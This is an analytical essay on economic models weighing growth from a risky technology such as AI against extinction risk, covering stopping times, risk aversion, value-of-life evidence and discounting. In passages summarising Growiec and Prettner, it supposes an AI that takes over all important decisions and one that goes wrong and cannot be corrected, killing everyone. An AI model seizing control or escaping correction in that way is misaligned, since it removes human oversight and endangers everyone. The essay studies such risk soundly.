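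Faster growth lengthens use by reducing v0/g, but the stopping time cannot exceed 1/δ, which is 100 years at an annual risk of 1%. At that risk, tripling growth from 10% to 30% only doubles the stopping time and raises the cumulative risk from 33% to 55%. Growiec and Prettner likewise find that faster growth under AI makes a logarithmic planner noticeably more tolerant of extinction risk. When γ is above 1, their planner tolerates very little risk however fast the growth.

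The three cells in the table with a cumulative risk of 33% all have a benefit–cost ratio of ten. Doubling both the growth rate and the annual catastrophe rate only halves the stopping time. For example, a technology with 20% growth and a 2% annual catastrophe rate produces the same 55-fold rise in consumption, at the same cumulative risk, as one with 10% growth and a 1% rate, but takes twenty years instead of forty.

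The Markus' Academy notes mention a debate about whether slowing AI would reduce its risks. In the simple model, running the technology at half speed would achieve nothing if it halved both growth and the annual catastrophe rate, because the planner would reach the same consumption at the same cumulative risk in eighty years instead of forty. Slowing down helps only if it lowers the risk proportionally more than it lowers growth, for example because people use the extra time to make the technology safer. The result also depends on Jones's assumption that all the growth and danger arrive at once, since otherwise a planner who discounts the future would care about the delay.

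### How much is at stake

The planner's extreme-sounding choices bring a fairly modest gain. Forty years of use at an annual catastrophe rate of 1% raises expected utility from 6 to 6.70, about as much as safely doubling consumption would.

This planner would be roughly indifferent between a guaranteed $80,000 a year for everyone and a gamble that either gives everyone $2.2 million a year or kills them. US consumption per person also roughly doubled over the past forty years without the technology. The simple model excludes such growth by holding consumption constant after a refusal.

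The gain is even smaller closer to the refusal threshold. At an annual rate of 1.25%, the best policy is worth as much as a safe 26% rise in consumption. At 1.5%, it is worth as much as a safe 3% rise, and the planner accepts a 9.5% risk of extinction to get it. Refusing the technology at that rate would be only a very small mistake by the model's standards.

| Years of use | Utility of survivors | Expected utility at 1% | Expected utility at 2% |
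|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 10 | 7 | 6.33 | 5.73 |
| 20 | 8 | 6.55 | 5.36 |
| 30 | 9 | 6.67 | 4.94 |
| 40 | 10 | 6.70 | 4.49 |
| 60 | 12 | 6.59 | 3.61 |
| 100 | 16 | 5.89 | 2.17 |

At an annual risk of 1%, expected utility changes little around the peak. The first twenty years provide 78% of the total gain, at a cumulative risk of 18%. The last ten of the forty years add only 0.04 to expected utility, as much as a safe 4% rise in consumption, while the cumulative risk climbs from 26% to 33%. Stopping after twenty years instead of forty would lose little expected utility and nearly halve the chance of extinction. In this model, the case for using the technology at all is therefore much stronger than the case for using it for the full forty years.

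If the 55-fold rise in consumption came as a single gamble, the planner would accept any risk below 40%, because a 60% chance of utility 10 is as good as a certain 6. The cumulative risk is only 33% because the planner can choose when to stop, and stops when another year is no longer worth its own risk. Jones told SIEPR that people with logarithmic preferences would take a one-in-three chance of killing everyone for a 50-fold rise in consumption, but they would also accept a somewhat higher risk.

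The difference between 33% and 40% leaves little room for error about the annual catastrophe rate. Suppose the planner believes the rate is 1% and chooses to use the technology for forty years. If the rate is really 1.28%, the cumulative risk is 40% and the whole gain disappears. If it is really 2%, the chance of survival is only 45% and expected utility is 4.49, below the 6 from refusing. That loss is as bad as a guaranteed fall in everyone's consumption from $40,000 to about $8,900 a year.

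The opposite mistake does less harm. A planner who believes the rate is 2% when it is really 1% will refuse, giving up a gain of 0.70. Forty years of use at a true rate of 2% loses 1.51, more than twice as much. Because all the danger comes in a single draw, the planner in this model cannot discover the mistake and stop early.

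## Risk aversion and wealth

The logarithmic planner uses the technology for forty years because v, the value of a year of life, takes that long to rise from six to ten. A planner with higher relative risk aversion, γ, also starts at six, so it has the same refusal threshold of 1.67% a year. But v then rises faster for this planner, so it stops using the technology much sooner.

### How γ changes the stopping time

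If γ is 2, a year's utility is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's American average, and the value of a year of life is

v(c) = 7c − 1

Today consumption c is 1 and v is 6. At an annual catastrophe rate of 1%, the planner stops when v reaches 10, at c = 11/7, or 1.57. At a growth rate of 10%, consumption takes 4.5 years to rise by 57%, and the cumulative risk over that time is 4.4%.

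By then the average American consumes $62,900 a year, and a year of life is worth ten times as much, $629,000. One more year of use would bring an expected loss of $6,290 and an equal gain, so the planner stops. A logarithmic planner with the same consumption values a year of life at only about $406,000. Its expected loss is $4,060 against the same $6,290 gain, so it makes sense to continue.

With γ = 3, v is 6.5c² − 0.5, which rises with the square of consumption. The planner stops after 2.4 years. For any γ above 1, Jones's solution gives

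T* = ln[(g/δ + k) / (v0 + k)] / [(γ − 1)g], where k = 1/(γ − 1)

or zero if the result is negative. He reports the results for γ = 1, 2 and 3. The table adds two values in between, all at an annual catastrophe rate of 1%.

| γ | Highest possible yearly utility | Stopping time | Rise in consumption | Cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No limit | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
| 1.2 | 11 | 15.5 years | 4.7-fold | 14% |
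| 1.5 | 8 | 8.1 years | 2.3-fold | 7.8% |
| 2 | 7 | 4.5 years | 1.57-fold | 4.4% |
| 3 | 6.5 | 2.4 years | 1.27-fold | 2.4% |

Most of the fall comes just above γ = 1. Raising γ from 1 to 1.2 cuts the forty years to fifteen, while raising it from 2 to 3 removes only two years. Jones correctly concludes that the best policy differs sharply between γ = 1 and γ = 2, but it also differs sharply for an economist who is unsure only whether γ is 1 or 1.2.

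A higher γ also limits how much cumulative risk the planner will accept from a very safe technology. Under logarithmic utility, the accepted cumulative risk rises towards 63% as the annual rate falls. With γ = 2, the planner would use a technology with an annual rate of 0.5% for 11 years, a cumulative risk of 5.3%, and one with a rate of 0.1% for 27 years, a cumulative risk of 2.6%. This planner would not accept a cumulative risk above about 5.4% at any growth rate or annual catastrophe rate. Tripling growth from 10% to 30% lengthens this planner's use only from 4.5 years to 5.0, whereas it doubles the logarithmic planner's use from 40 years to 80.

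Underestimating γ does more harm than overestimating it. If γ is really 2, following the logarithmic planner's forty-year policy is as bad as a guaranteed fall in everyone's consumption from $40,000 to about $17,200. If γ is really 1, stopping after 4.5 years is as good as a guaranteed 18% rise in consumption, although the full forty years would be as good as a guaranteed doubling. A planner who can't tell which value is right has good reason to prefer the shorter period.

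### Infinite consumption

When γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling equal to the life constant ū. With γ = 2 the ceiling is 7, so even infinite consumption would add only one unit to today's utility of 6. Suppose a planner can either keep today's consumption forever or take a single gamble between infinite consumption and extinction. With γ = 2, the planner would accept an extinction risk of up to 1 in 7, or 14%, because a 6/7 chance of utility 7 is as good as a certain 6. With γ = 3, the ceiling is 6.5 and the largest acceptable risk is 1 in 13, or 7.7%.

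Jones examines this case in his second model, where society adopts AI permanently or not at all. Economists call the extreme version a singularity: growth speeds up so much that consumption becomes infinite in a finite time. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year. The table gives his one-time risk cut-offs when AI has no effect on ordinary death rates. (They are much higher for γ = 2 and 3 if AI also lengthens lives.)

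| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

The cut-offs for infinite consumption are lower than 14% and 7.7% because people who refuse AI in this model still get richer through ordinary growth, which raises their utility towards the same ceiling. This growth halves the acceptable risk for γ = 2 and cuts it by two-thirds for γ = 3.

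With γ = 2, growth of 10% already justifies more than two-thirds of the risk that infinite consumption would, because people near the upper limit of utility have little left to gain. With γ = 1.01, moving from 10% growth to infinite consumption raises the cut-off from 35% to 93%. With γ exactly 1, the cut-off for infinite consumption would be 100%.

Utility also has a ceiling at γ = 1.01, but the ceiling is 106, and consumption would have to grow more than 10^27-fold for utility to reach half that level. Growiec and Prettner point out that output cannot physically become infinite. The 93% figure therefore reflects how the utility function behaves at absurdly high levels of consumption, and has little bearing on how much risk to accept for any growth that could happen. This objection applies less to the cut-offs for γ = 2 and 3, where most of the benefit comes from the first few doublings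 of consumption.

### Why logarithmic utility is the boundary case

Below γ = 1, the planner may have no best stopping time. Take γ = 0.5. Utility is then ū + 2√c, and ū has to be 4 for v to be six today. With 10% growth, √c grows at 5% a year, so at an annual catastrophe rate of 2% expected utility is

e^(−0.02T) × (4 + 2e^(0.05T)) = 4e^(−0.02T) + 2e^(0.03T)

The first term shrinks to nothing and the second grows without limit.

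| Years of use | Chance of survival | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 6.00 |
| 5.8 | 89% | 5.94 |
| 11.4 | 80% | 6.00 |
| 50 | 37% | 10.4 |
| 100 | 14% | 40.7 |
| 200 | 1.8% | 807 |

The first years of using the technology lower expected utility, because v starts at six and the benefit–cost ratio is only five. But v falls towards two as people get richer, and it drops below five after 5.8 years. From then on, each further year raises expected utility, even though survival becomes less likely. Whatever number of years the planner picks, a larger number is better. Yet never switching the technology off would make extinction certain and give an expected utility of zero, the worst result available, so none of the planner's choices maximises expected utility.

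The trouble arises whenever (1 − γ)g is larger than δ, because the utility of survivors then grows faster than the chance of survival shrinks. With 10% growth, that means any γ below 0.9 at an annual rate of 1%, and any γ below 0.8 at 2%. (The value of a year of life need not be falling. With v at six today, it falls with consumption only if γ is below 5/6.)

A planner with logarithmic utility always has a stopping time, however small the annual catastrophe rate. Survivors' utility rises by the same amount each year, while the chance of survival shrinks by a constant percentage, which eventually outweighs the gain. For any γ below 1, the planner has no stopping time if the technology is safe enough. The logarithm is therefore the least cautious member of its family that guarantees a stopping time.

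### Differences in income

The value of a year of life depends on consumption, so the refusal threshold does too. The table shows the threshold for societies with half and twice the average American consumption, when the technology brings 10% growth.

| Consumption per person | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 8.9% |
| $40,000 | 1.67% | 1.67% | 1.67% |
| $80,000 | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

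For a given γ, every society that uses the technology stops at the same level of consumption, whatever its starting income. With a 1% annual risk of catastrophe, that level is $2.2 million under logarithmic utility and $62,900 with γ = 2. A society with logarithmic utility would therefore use the technology for 47 years if it started from $20,000 and for 33 years if it started from $80,000. With γ = 2, the poorer society would use it for 11 years, and the richer one would refuse it because its consumption is already above $62,900.

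Jones expects the same division among individuals. Poor people, whether in the least developed countries or in the United States, have more to gain from higher living standards, so they should be more willing to risk their lives than people who are rich or very risk-averse. His model assumes equal consumption, so it doesn't cover how a planner should settle such a disagreement. With γ = 2 and an annual rate of 1%, every American who consumes more than $62,900 a year would vote against starting, while under logarithmic utility only those who consume more than $2.2 million would.

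Jones's remark about risk-averse people needs a qualification, because below $40,000 a higher γ makes people more willing to start. At $20,000 the threshold is 1.9% under logarithmic utility and 8.9% with γ = 3. Jones sets v to six at the American average for every γ, so a higher γ makes v fall faster below that average. At low incomes v falls too far, dropping below one for anyone who consumes less than about $11,400 a year with γ = 2, or about $19,200 with γ = 3. Jones notes a reason to doubt values below one: people would surely give up a year's consumption to be alive to consume it.

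### How the value of life changes with income

These differences between rich and poor can be checked, because economists have measured the income elasticity of the value of a statistical life. This is the percentage by which the value rises when income rises by 1%. In Jones's model the value of a life is proportional to u(c)/u′(c). When consumption rises by 1%, utility rises by 1/v per cent and marginal utility falls by γ per cent, so the elasticity is

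γ + 1/v

With v at six, the elasticity is 1.17 under logarithmic utility, 2.17 with γ = 2 and 3.17 with γ = 3. v would be the same at every income if the elasticity were one, and lower for richer people if it were below one.

The broadest evidence comes from the OECD's *Potential VSL adjustment factors*, a chapter in a review of how governments value risks to life. It pools 3,870 estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL) from 276 studies in 49 countries, covering 1970 to 2023. Its main estimate of the elasticity of VSL with respect to GDP per person is 1.11, with a confidence interval from 0.67 to 1.55, and most of the alternative calculations give about one or slightly more. Subtracting 1/6 from the main estimate and its interval gives a γ of 0.94 and a range from 0.5 to 1.4. Logarithmic utility (γ = 1) is near the middle of that range, and γ = 2 is well outside it.

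Earlier estimates are similar or lower. Viscusi and Masterman (2017), in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, estimated an elasticity just above one outside the United States and 0.5 to 0.7 within it. Masterman and Viscusi (2018), in *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, used surveys in which people state what they would pay for safety. They found an average elasticity between 0.94 and 1.05, or between 0.65 and 0.80 after allowing for other differences between the studies.

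The American figures are hard to reconcile with any version of Jones's model with γ of 1 or more, since all of these imply an elasticity above 1. If the elasticity is 0.6, doubling an American's consumption would lower v from 6 to about 4.5 and raise the refusal threshold from 1.67% to 2.2%. Richer Americans would then accept a higher risk than poorer ones, the opposite of what Jones expects. However, the OECD finds that estimates for high-income countries are unstable, ranging from −0.6 to 1.5, partly because incomes in those countries differ too little.

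Estimates of the elasticity for low- and middle-income countries are higher, between 1.16 and 2.14. The elasticity in the logarithmic model is also higher at low incomes. At $800 a year v is only 2.1, so the elasticity is 1.48, compared with 1.17 at $40,000. The higher estimates therefore don't by themselves require a higher γ.

Comparisons of countries at one time may be a poor guide to what happens when one society grows richer, which is the case the planner cares about. The OECD describes several attempts to follow the same population over time. Costa and Kahn used American wages from 1940 to 1980 and found an elasticity of 1.5 to 2.0, which would put γ between 1.3 and 1.8. Hammitt and colleagues compared Chinese surveys from 2005 and 2016 and found an elasticity of about 3. These figures are calculated as if income caused the whole rise in the value of life, so they will be too high if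 people also came to care more about safety for other reasons. Hammitt and colleagues first found elasticities of 2 to 5 in Taiwanese wage data, then 0.65 to 0.91 after allowing for workers choosing their own combinations of pay and danger. Two Czech surveys five years apart gave an elasticity of 0.77.

This evidence supports a γ near 1 more than a γ of 2, though values around 1.5 remain possible given the studies over time. The estimates are too imprecise to determine the stopping time. At an annual rate of 1%, the OECD's main estimate implies about 75 years of use, the top of its confidence interval implies about ten, and the bottom implies no stopping time.

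### Evidence from investment and saving

Economists more often estimate γ from how people save and invest. Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies that use the Euler equation, which links consumption growth to the returns on savings and investments. The reported estimates are too high on average because researchers and journals tend to favour large, statistically significant results. After correcting for this, Elminejad and colleagues put average risk aversion at about 1 in economics research and between 2 and 7 in finance.

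In *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think*, an earlier version of the paper, Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2022) found that selective publication had inflated the average estimate of risk aversion about seven-fold. They also collected the values that economists assume in their models, and the most common was 10. Many modellers cite a 1985 paper that called 10 a reasonable upper bound.

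Elminejad and colleagues reject the reading that an average of 1 supports logarithmic utility. In the family of functions Jones uses, γ also determines how readily people move consumption from one year to another when interest rates change. Economists call this the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, and in this family it always equals 1/γ, so logarithmic utility requires it to be 1. Havranek's earlier review of studies of saving put it at about a third, which would make γ about 3. No single function in this family can therefore describe both the investors in the economics studies and the savers in Havranek's review.

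A serious objection to using a single γ is that it has to represent how much people dislike gambling with their consumption, how much they dislike consuming unequal amounts in different years, and how the value of their lives changes as they get richer. Growiec and Prettner accept that it is far from obvious how a person's willingness to let consumption vary over time relates to humanity's willingness to risk extinction. They suggest that future work should use Epstein–Zin–Weil preferences, which are more general and have separate numbers for attitudes to risk and to timing.

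The objection has limited force against Jones's simple model. Everything in that model happens at once, so nobody saves, and every survivor consumes a known amount, so nobody faces risk over how much they consume. γ therefore determines only how v changes as consumption rises, which makes evidence on the value of life the most relevant and estimates from share prices the least. When growth and danger are spread over time, as in Growiec and Prettner's model, attitudes to timing also matter.

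A planner could also apply the stopping rule to v directly, without using γ. If the income elasticity of the value of life is the same at all incomes, then at an annual rate of 1% the OECD's main estimate of 1.11 gives a stopping time of 47 years, and the top of its interval gives nine. Jones's forty years falls within this range. But the evidence comes from people with ordinary incomes, and the logarithmic planner assumes that the pattern continues until everybody has $2.2 million a year. If extra consumption loses value faster than the logarithm implies among the very rich, forty years is too long even if the logarithm describes everyone alive today. The stopping point for γ = 2 is $62,900, so it doesn't depend on extrapolating to such high incomes.

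### Results when growth and danger last

Growiec and Prettner regard a γ of 1.5 as realistic, and compare it with 0.7, 1 and 2. They include the values of 1 and below because political leaders or the heads of AI companies might make the decision for everyone, and such people may be much less averse to risk than the average person.

Their model concerns an AI that takes over all important decisions. If its goals fit human wellbeing, it speeds up growth, and if they don't, everyone dies. In their case with 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, they vary how the extinction risk arrives:

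- It comes all at once, when the AI takes over.
- Extinction is certain, but happens only after a fixed number of years.
- The danger rises with consumption towards an upper limit. At today's consumption the annual rate is already about nine-tenths of the limit, so this is nearly a constant annual catastrophe rate, but with no way to switch the AI off.

The table shows the most dangerous version of each that the planner would accept. The figures in brackets are based on a constant annual rate and a v of six in place of the very high value of life built into their utility function.

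| γ | Immediate extinction risk | Years until certain extinction | Annual catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% (59%) | 42 (34) | 1.7% (2.3%) |
| 1.5 | 0.28% (16%) | 196 (63) | 0.009% (0.54%) |
| 2 | 0.001% (8%) | 379 (85) | 0.00004% (0.25%) |

With γ = 0.7, the planner would accept any immediate risk short of certain extinction. Survivors' utility eventually grows at 9% a year, which exceeds the 3% discount rate, so their total discounted utility is infinite even though consumption is always finite.

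Growiec and Prettner conclude that a planner with a realistic γ would avoid such an AI in nearly all their scenarios unless it was almost completely safe. The bracketed figures support a milder conclusion. Raising γ from 1 to 1.5 cuts the acceptable immediate risk by almost three-quarters and the acceptable annual rate by about as much, but the planner would still accept a 16% chance of immediate extinction.

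They also consider an AI that begins with the right goals but may later go wrong and can't be corrected, killing everyone after fifty years. The AI also carries a 0.003% chance of immediate extinction. With γ = 1.5, the planner would accept at most a 1.2% chance of the later catastrophe. The logarithmic planner would accept the AI even if that catastrophe were certain, because 42 years of such growth are enough to make up for extinction. With γ = 2, the planner would refuse the AI even if it had no chance of going wrong later, because the 0.003% immediate risk is already too high.

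Greater patience makes a planner with logarithmic utility accept more risk, but it makes a planner whose utility has a ceiling accept less. Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient society would accept a higher immediate risk. This is true under logarithmic utility, where lowering the discount rate from 3% to 0.2% raises the acceptable risk from 45% to 88%. But with γ = 1.5, which puts a ceiling on utility, the acceptable risk in their own figures falls from 0.28% to 0.08%. A logarithmic planner gains from faster growth for as long as it lasts, so giving more weight to the distant future makes the gamble more attractive. When utility has a ceiling, ordinary growth eventually brings people almost as close to it as rapid growth would, so giving more weight to the distant future mainly increases what the planner stands to lose.

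## What refusal means: ordinary growth, other dangers and technologies that cannot be switched off

So far, refusing the technology has meant living at today's consumption forever, in complete safety. In reality, American consumption per person would keep growing at about 2% a year, and nuclear weapons and engineered diseases would still exist. Ordinary growth makes refusal more attractive, while other dangers make it less so. Weighing either against the technology requires a model in which growth and danger unfold over time instead of arriving in one draw.

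### Growth and danger spread over time

Suppose consumption grows year by year while the technology runs, and a catastrophe can strike at any moment of use. If it strikes in the thirty-first year, people have had thirty good years first. The planner chooses T to maximise

∫[0 to T] e^(−(ρ+δ)t) × u(c(t)) dt + e^(−δT) × ∫[T to ∞] e^(−ρt) × u(c(t)) dt

The first part is the utility of the years of use, discounted and weighted by the chance that humanity is still alive. The second is the utility of all the years after the switch-off, weighted by the chance that humanity survives until then.

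If consumption stays constant after the switch-off, the old stopping rule still applies. The later years are worth u(c)/ρ in total. Another year of use creates a chance δ of losing that total, but it also raises consumption in every later year by a proportion g, which is worth g × c × u′(c)/ρ. Both the loss and the gain contain 1/ρ, so the discount rate cancels and the planner continues while v is below g/δ. At 10% growth and an annual catastrophe rate of 1%, the logarithmic planner still stops after forty years.

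The discount rate now affects how much the planner gains. At a rate of 5%, forty years of use raises each person's expected total utility from 120 to 128, compared with 134 when all the growth comes at once. At 1%, it raises the total from 600 to 662, compared with 670. An impatient planner loses a larger share of the gain by having to wait for the growth.

Looking one year ahead is still enough for any γ of 1 or more, because v only rises. For the same reason, a planner who has switched the technology off never wants to restart it.

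### Ordinary growth after the switch-off

Now let consumption grow at the background rate, g0, whenever the technology is off. Under logarithmic utility, the years after the switch-off have a total value of v/ρ + g0/ρ², and the planner continues while

v + g0/ρ < (g − g0)/δ

The right-hand side is smaller than before because the planner would have had growth of g0 anyway, so only the extra growth, g − g0, counts in the technology's favour. The left-hand side is larger because a catastrophe would now destroy future growth as well as today's standard of living. Ordinary growth raises utility by g0 every year, which a planner who discounts at ρ values as much as an immediate, permanent increase of g0/ρ in annual utility. If both rates are 2%, that increase is one unit, the same as making everybody 2.7 times as rich immediately.

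Without ordinary growth, the first year of use at an annual catastrophe rate of 1% brings an expected loss of $2,400 and a gain of $4,000. With 2% ordinary growth and a 2% discount rate, the loss is $2,800 and the gain is $3,200. Lowering the discount rate to 1% raises the loss to $3,200, which equals the gain, so the planner doesn't start using the technology.

The stopping time is

T* = [(g − g0)/δ − g0/ρ − v0] / g

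or zero if the result is negative. Counting only the extra growth takes twenty years off the original forty. The future growth at stake takes off another five years at a discount rate of 4%, ten at 2% and twenty at 1%.

| | No ordinary growth | 2% growth, ρ = 4% | 2% growth, ρ = 2% | 2% growth, ρ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping time | 40 years | 15 years | 10 years | None |
| Rise in consumption during use | 55-fold | 4.5-fold | 2.7-fold | None |
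| Cumulative risk | 33% | 14% | 9.5% | None |
| Refusal threshold | 1.67% | 1.23% | 1.14% | 1.0% |

The discount rate matters again because the technology and ordinary growth bring their benefits at different times. A few years of use make people richer by a fixed proportion, while ordinary growth keeps making them richer for as long as they survive. The lower the discount rate, the more ordinary growth outweighs the gain from the technology. At a discount rate of 0.1%, the planner would refuse the technology at any annual catastrophe rate above 0.31%. Governments mostly use discount rates at which the technology is still worth using in this example. Houlden noted in 2024 that the White House had endorsed 2% and the British government 3.5%. Those rates give ten and fourteen years of use respectively.

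Even where the planner still uses the technology, the gain is small. At a discount rate of 4%, fifteen years of use is worth as much as a safe, permanent 9% rise in consumption, and at 2%, ten years is worth as much as a 5% rise. The planner accepts a 14% chance of extinction in the first case and a 9.5% chance in the second, for a gain that ordinary growth would provide within five years.

Houlden made the same change to Jones's model in the second half of his summary, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2024. He let the danger arrive over time, added 2% growth outside the years of use and found that the stopping time fell from 37 years to 15. His figures fit 10% growth under the technology, an annual catastrophe rate of 1% and a discount rate of 5%. He set γ to 1.01 to avoid writing a separate function for the logarithm; with exactly logarithmic utility, the stopping time would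 fall from 40 years to 16.

Houlden also reports that ordinary growth can rule out using the technology at all. With γ = 2, this happens at every discount rate below 7%, although the same planner would use the technology for 4.5 years without ordinary growth. Ordinary growth alone eventually brings utility close to its ceiling, so the technology only gets people there sooner.

Without ordinary growth, the refusal threshold is 1.67% for every γ. With 2% ordinary growth and a 2% discount rate, it is 1.14% for γ = 1, 0.62% for γ = 2 and 0.42% for γ = 3. Risk aversion therefore affects whether to start using the technology as well as when to stop.

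Houlden describes the effect of ordinary growth on his results as fairly modest. That is reasonable when the technology brings 30% growth, since at a discount rate of 2% ordinary growth shortens the logarithmic planner's use only from eighty years to seventy. But the effect is not modest in Jones's main example, where ordinary growth removes at least half of the planner's forty years of use at any discount rate.

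### Adjusting the value of life for expected growth

A planner who expects growth should also re-estimate v0. If the 40-year-old in Jones's calculation expects to get 2% richer every year, part of the $10 million value of a statistical life reflects that growth. Utility in the average remaining year is then 0.4 higher than today's, because the midpoint of the remaining years is twenty years away. Today's v therefore has to be 5.6 instead of 6 to give the same total.

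This adjustment restores only a little of the lost time. With a 1% annual catastrophe rate, it raises the stopping time from fifteen years to nineteen if the discount rate is 4%, from ten to fourteen if it is 2%, and from zero to four if it is 1%.

The adjustment still counts all forty years equally. If people discount their own future at 2%, the same $10 million implies a v0 of about 8.4, even after allowing for growth. The refusal threshold for a planner who also discounts at 2% then falls to 0.85%, so the planner refuses a technology with a 1% annual risk. The planner also refuses it if both discount rates are 1% or both are 4%. Jones's second model allows the planner's rate to differ from people's own. But a planner who uses the same rate as them and accounts for ordinary growth should refuse the technology that a planner in the simple model would use for forty years.

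### A technology that cannot be switched off

So far the planner has been able to end the danger at any time. If the technology is permanent once adopted, the only choice is whether to adopt it. Permanent adoption under logarithmic utility has an expected value of

v0/(ρ+δ) + g/(ρ+δ)²

and refusal has a value of

v0/ρ + g0/ρ²

The annual catastrophe rate appears next to the discount rate because both reduce the weight of later years, one through extinction and the other through impatience. Unlike the one-time risk in Jones's second model, this one recurs every year, so extinction is eventually certain.

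The logarithmic planner may adopt a technology that is certain to cause extinction eventually. With an annual catastrophe rate of 1%, a discount rate of 2% and no ordinary growth, permanent adoption is worth 311 and refusal is worth 300. The catastrophe takes a hundred years to arrive on average, and the planner cares much less about what happens after that. With 2% ordinary growth, refusal is worth 350, so the planner refuses.

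The table shows the highest annual catastrophe rate at which the planner would start, with and without an off switch.

| Discount rate | Off switch, no ordinary growth | No off switch, no ordinary growth | Off switch, 2% ordinary growth | No off switch, 2% ordinary growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1.67% | 1.27% | 1.23% | 0.94% |
| 2% | 1.67% | 1.08% | 1.14% | 0.75% |
| 1% | 1.67% | 0.88% | 1.00% | 0.55% |

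With ordinary growth and a 2% discount rate, the planner would accept an annual catastrophe rate of up to 1.14% from a technology with an off switch, but only 0.75% from one without. Between those two rates, the planner should adopt the technology only if it can be switched off later.

Even a small chance that a technology cannot be switched off can be reason enough to refuse it. With a 1% annual catastrophe rate, a 2% discount rate and 2% ordinary growth, the planner intends to stop using the technology after ten years. The planner should refuse it if the chance that it will turn out to be impossible to switch off is more than about 5.5%, because the gain from ten years of use is small and the loss from being stuck with the technology afterwards is many times larger.

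Greater patience makes the logarithmic planner accept a higher one-time risk but a lower annual one. An annual risk accumulates, and a more patient planner gives more weight to the distant years, by which time humanity has probably died out. Lowering the discount rate from 4% to 1% therefore cuts the acceptable annual risk from 0.94% to 0.55%.

### Other dangers

Refusing the technology also leaves people exposed to other dangers that could end the world. If these have an annual rate h whether or not the technology is running, only the danger that the technology adds should count against it. If the total danger is 2% a year with the technology and 1% without it, δ is 1%.

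Houlden points out that a 1% annual chance of extinction from other causes has the same effect as discounting the future by an extra 1% a year. The planner therefore continues while

v + g0/(ρ+h) < (g − g0)/δ

With 2% ordinary growth, a 2% discount rate and an added danger of 1% a year from the technology, the stopping time is ten years if the rest of the world is safe and thirteen if other dangers also amount to 1% a year. Other dangers lengthen the stopping time because they make the future less secure, so the planner has less to lose by using the technology.

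If the technology lowers the total danger, δ is negative. The planner then never refuses it or switches it off, because it brings faster growth and more safety.

A technology might also be dangerous at first and make the world safer afterwards. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares this to surgery for a patient with advanced heart disease. The patient might live several more months without the operation, with a small but growing risk of dying each day. Surgery carries a much higher immediate risk but could add many years of better health.

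In the model, if the operation removes all other danger and leaves consumption unchanged, and there is no ordinary growth, the largest one-time risk worth accepting is h/(ρ+h). At a discount rate ρ of 2%, that is 33% if the annual risk h from other dangers is 1%, and 4.8% if it is 0.1%.

The size of h therefore matters a great deal, and almost all of h comes from human activity. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues put the natural rate of human extinction below one in 870,000 a year. A common figure for all dangers together, 0.1% a year, comes from the economist Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate change. At that rate, other dangers lengthen the ten-year stopping time by only about six months, unless the technology also makes the world safer.

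### Growth as a way out of danger

Other dangers may rise or fall as society develops. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) object that earlier work on this trade-off assumes stagnation is perfectly safe. If dangerous technologies already exist, further development can reduce the danger by producing protective technologies sooner and by making people rich enough to spend more on safety. They conclude that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

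The version from the previous year, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), begins with danger that depends only on the level of technology. A society at a given level remains exposed to that level's dangers until it moves on. If it develops twice as fast, it spends half as long at each level and accumulates half the risk there. Writing A for the level of technology, δ(A) for the annual danger at that level and s(A) for the speed at which society passes through it, accumulated risk is

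∫ δ(A)/s(A) dA

If this total is infinite, a catastrophe is certain and faster growth can't make it more likely. If the total is finite, faster growth reduces it. Stopping at any level where the danger is above zero, however low, makes a catastrophe certain eventually.

This argument gives no reason to expect later technology to be safer, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who can give up consumption for safety. In their main model the planner consumes a share x of what technology allows, and the annual danger is

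δ̄ × A^α × x^β

where δ̄, α and β are positive constants. Better technology increases the danger if x stays the same, and a lower x reduces it. While people are poor, the planner spends nothing on safety and the danger rises. Once they are richer, extra consumption matters less and their lives are worth more, so the planner gives up a growing share of consumption and the danger falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern that economists have described for pollution.

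In their simulation, γ is 1.5, and both technological growth and the discount rate are 2%. The annual risk is about 0.1% today and peaks in about 25 years. Humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. Jumping ahead ten years raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

Logarithmic utility (γ = 1) gives a much worse result, because humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1. The logarithmic planner continues to value extra consumption too highly to reduce the danger fast enough. With the other numbers from the simulation, the annual danger eventually falls to about 1/t in year t, or 0.1% in year 1,000 and 0.01% in year 10,000. At those rates, only about one in ten of the societies alive in year 1,000 would still exist in year 10,000, and the proportion keeps shrinking towards zero. The planner in this problem therefore can't count on growth to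 make humanity permanently safe.

### What the argument implies for a risky technology

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's reasoning can be turned into a rough allowance for the stopping problem. A year at 10% growth takes society as far as five years at 2%. If the technology's growth moves society along the same path, each year of use spares people four years of ordinary danger. At 0.1% a year, that saves about 0.4% of risk, and near the peak of the simulated curve it saves about 0.7%. Neither is enough to offset an annual catastrophe rate of 1%, though either would offset one of 0.3%. (This leaves out any extra spending on safety because people expect a richer future.)

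The allowance also concerns whether humanity survives indefinitely, which is the question Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask but matters little to a discounting planner. If society stagnated at a danger of 0.1% a year, it would take about 430 years to accumulate as much risk as their growing society ever faces. A planner with a 2% discount rate gives a year that far ahead less than a five-thousandth of the weight of the current year. Such a planner could sensibly prefer centuries of low danger to a more dangerous transition, even knowing that stagnation ends in catastrophe. A participant in the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* similarly suggested that speeding through the dangerous period is less attractive if danger is low now and the peak is high enough.

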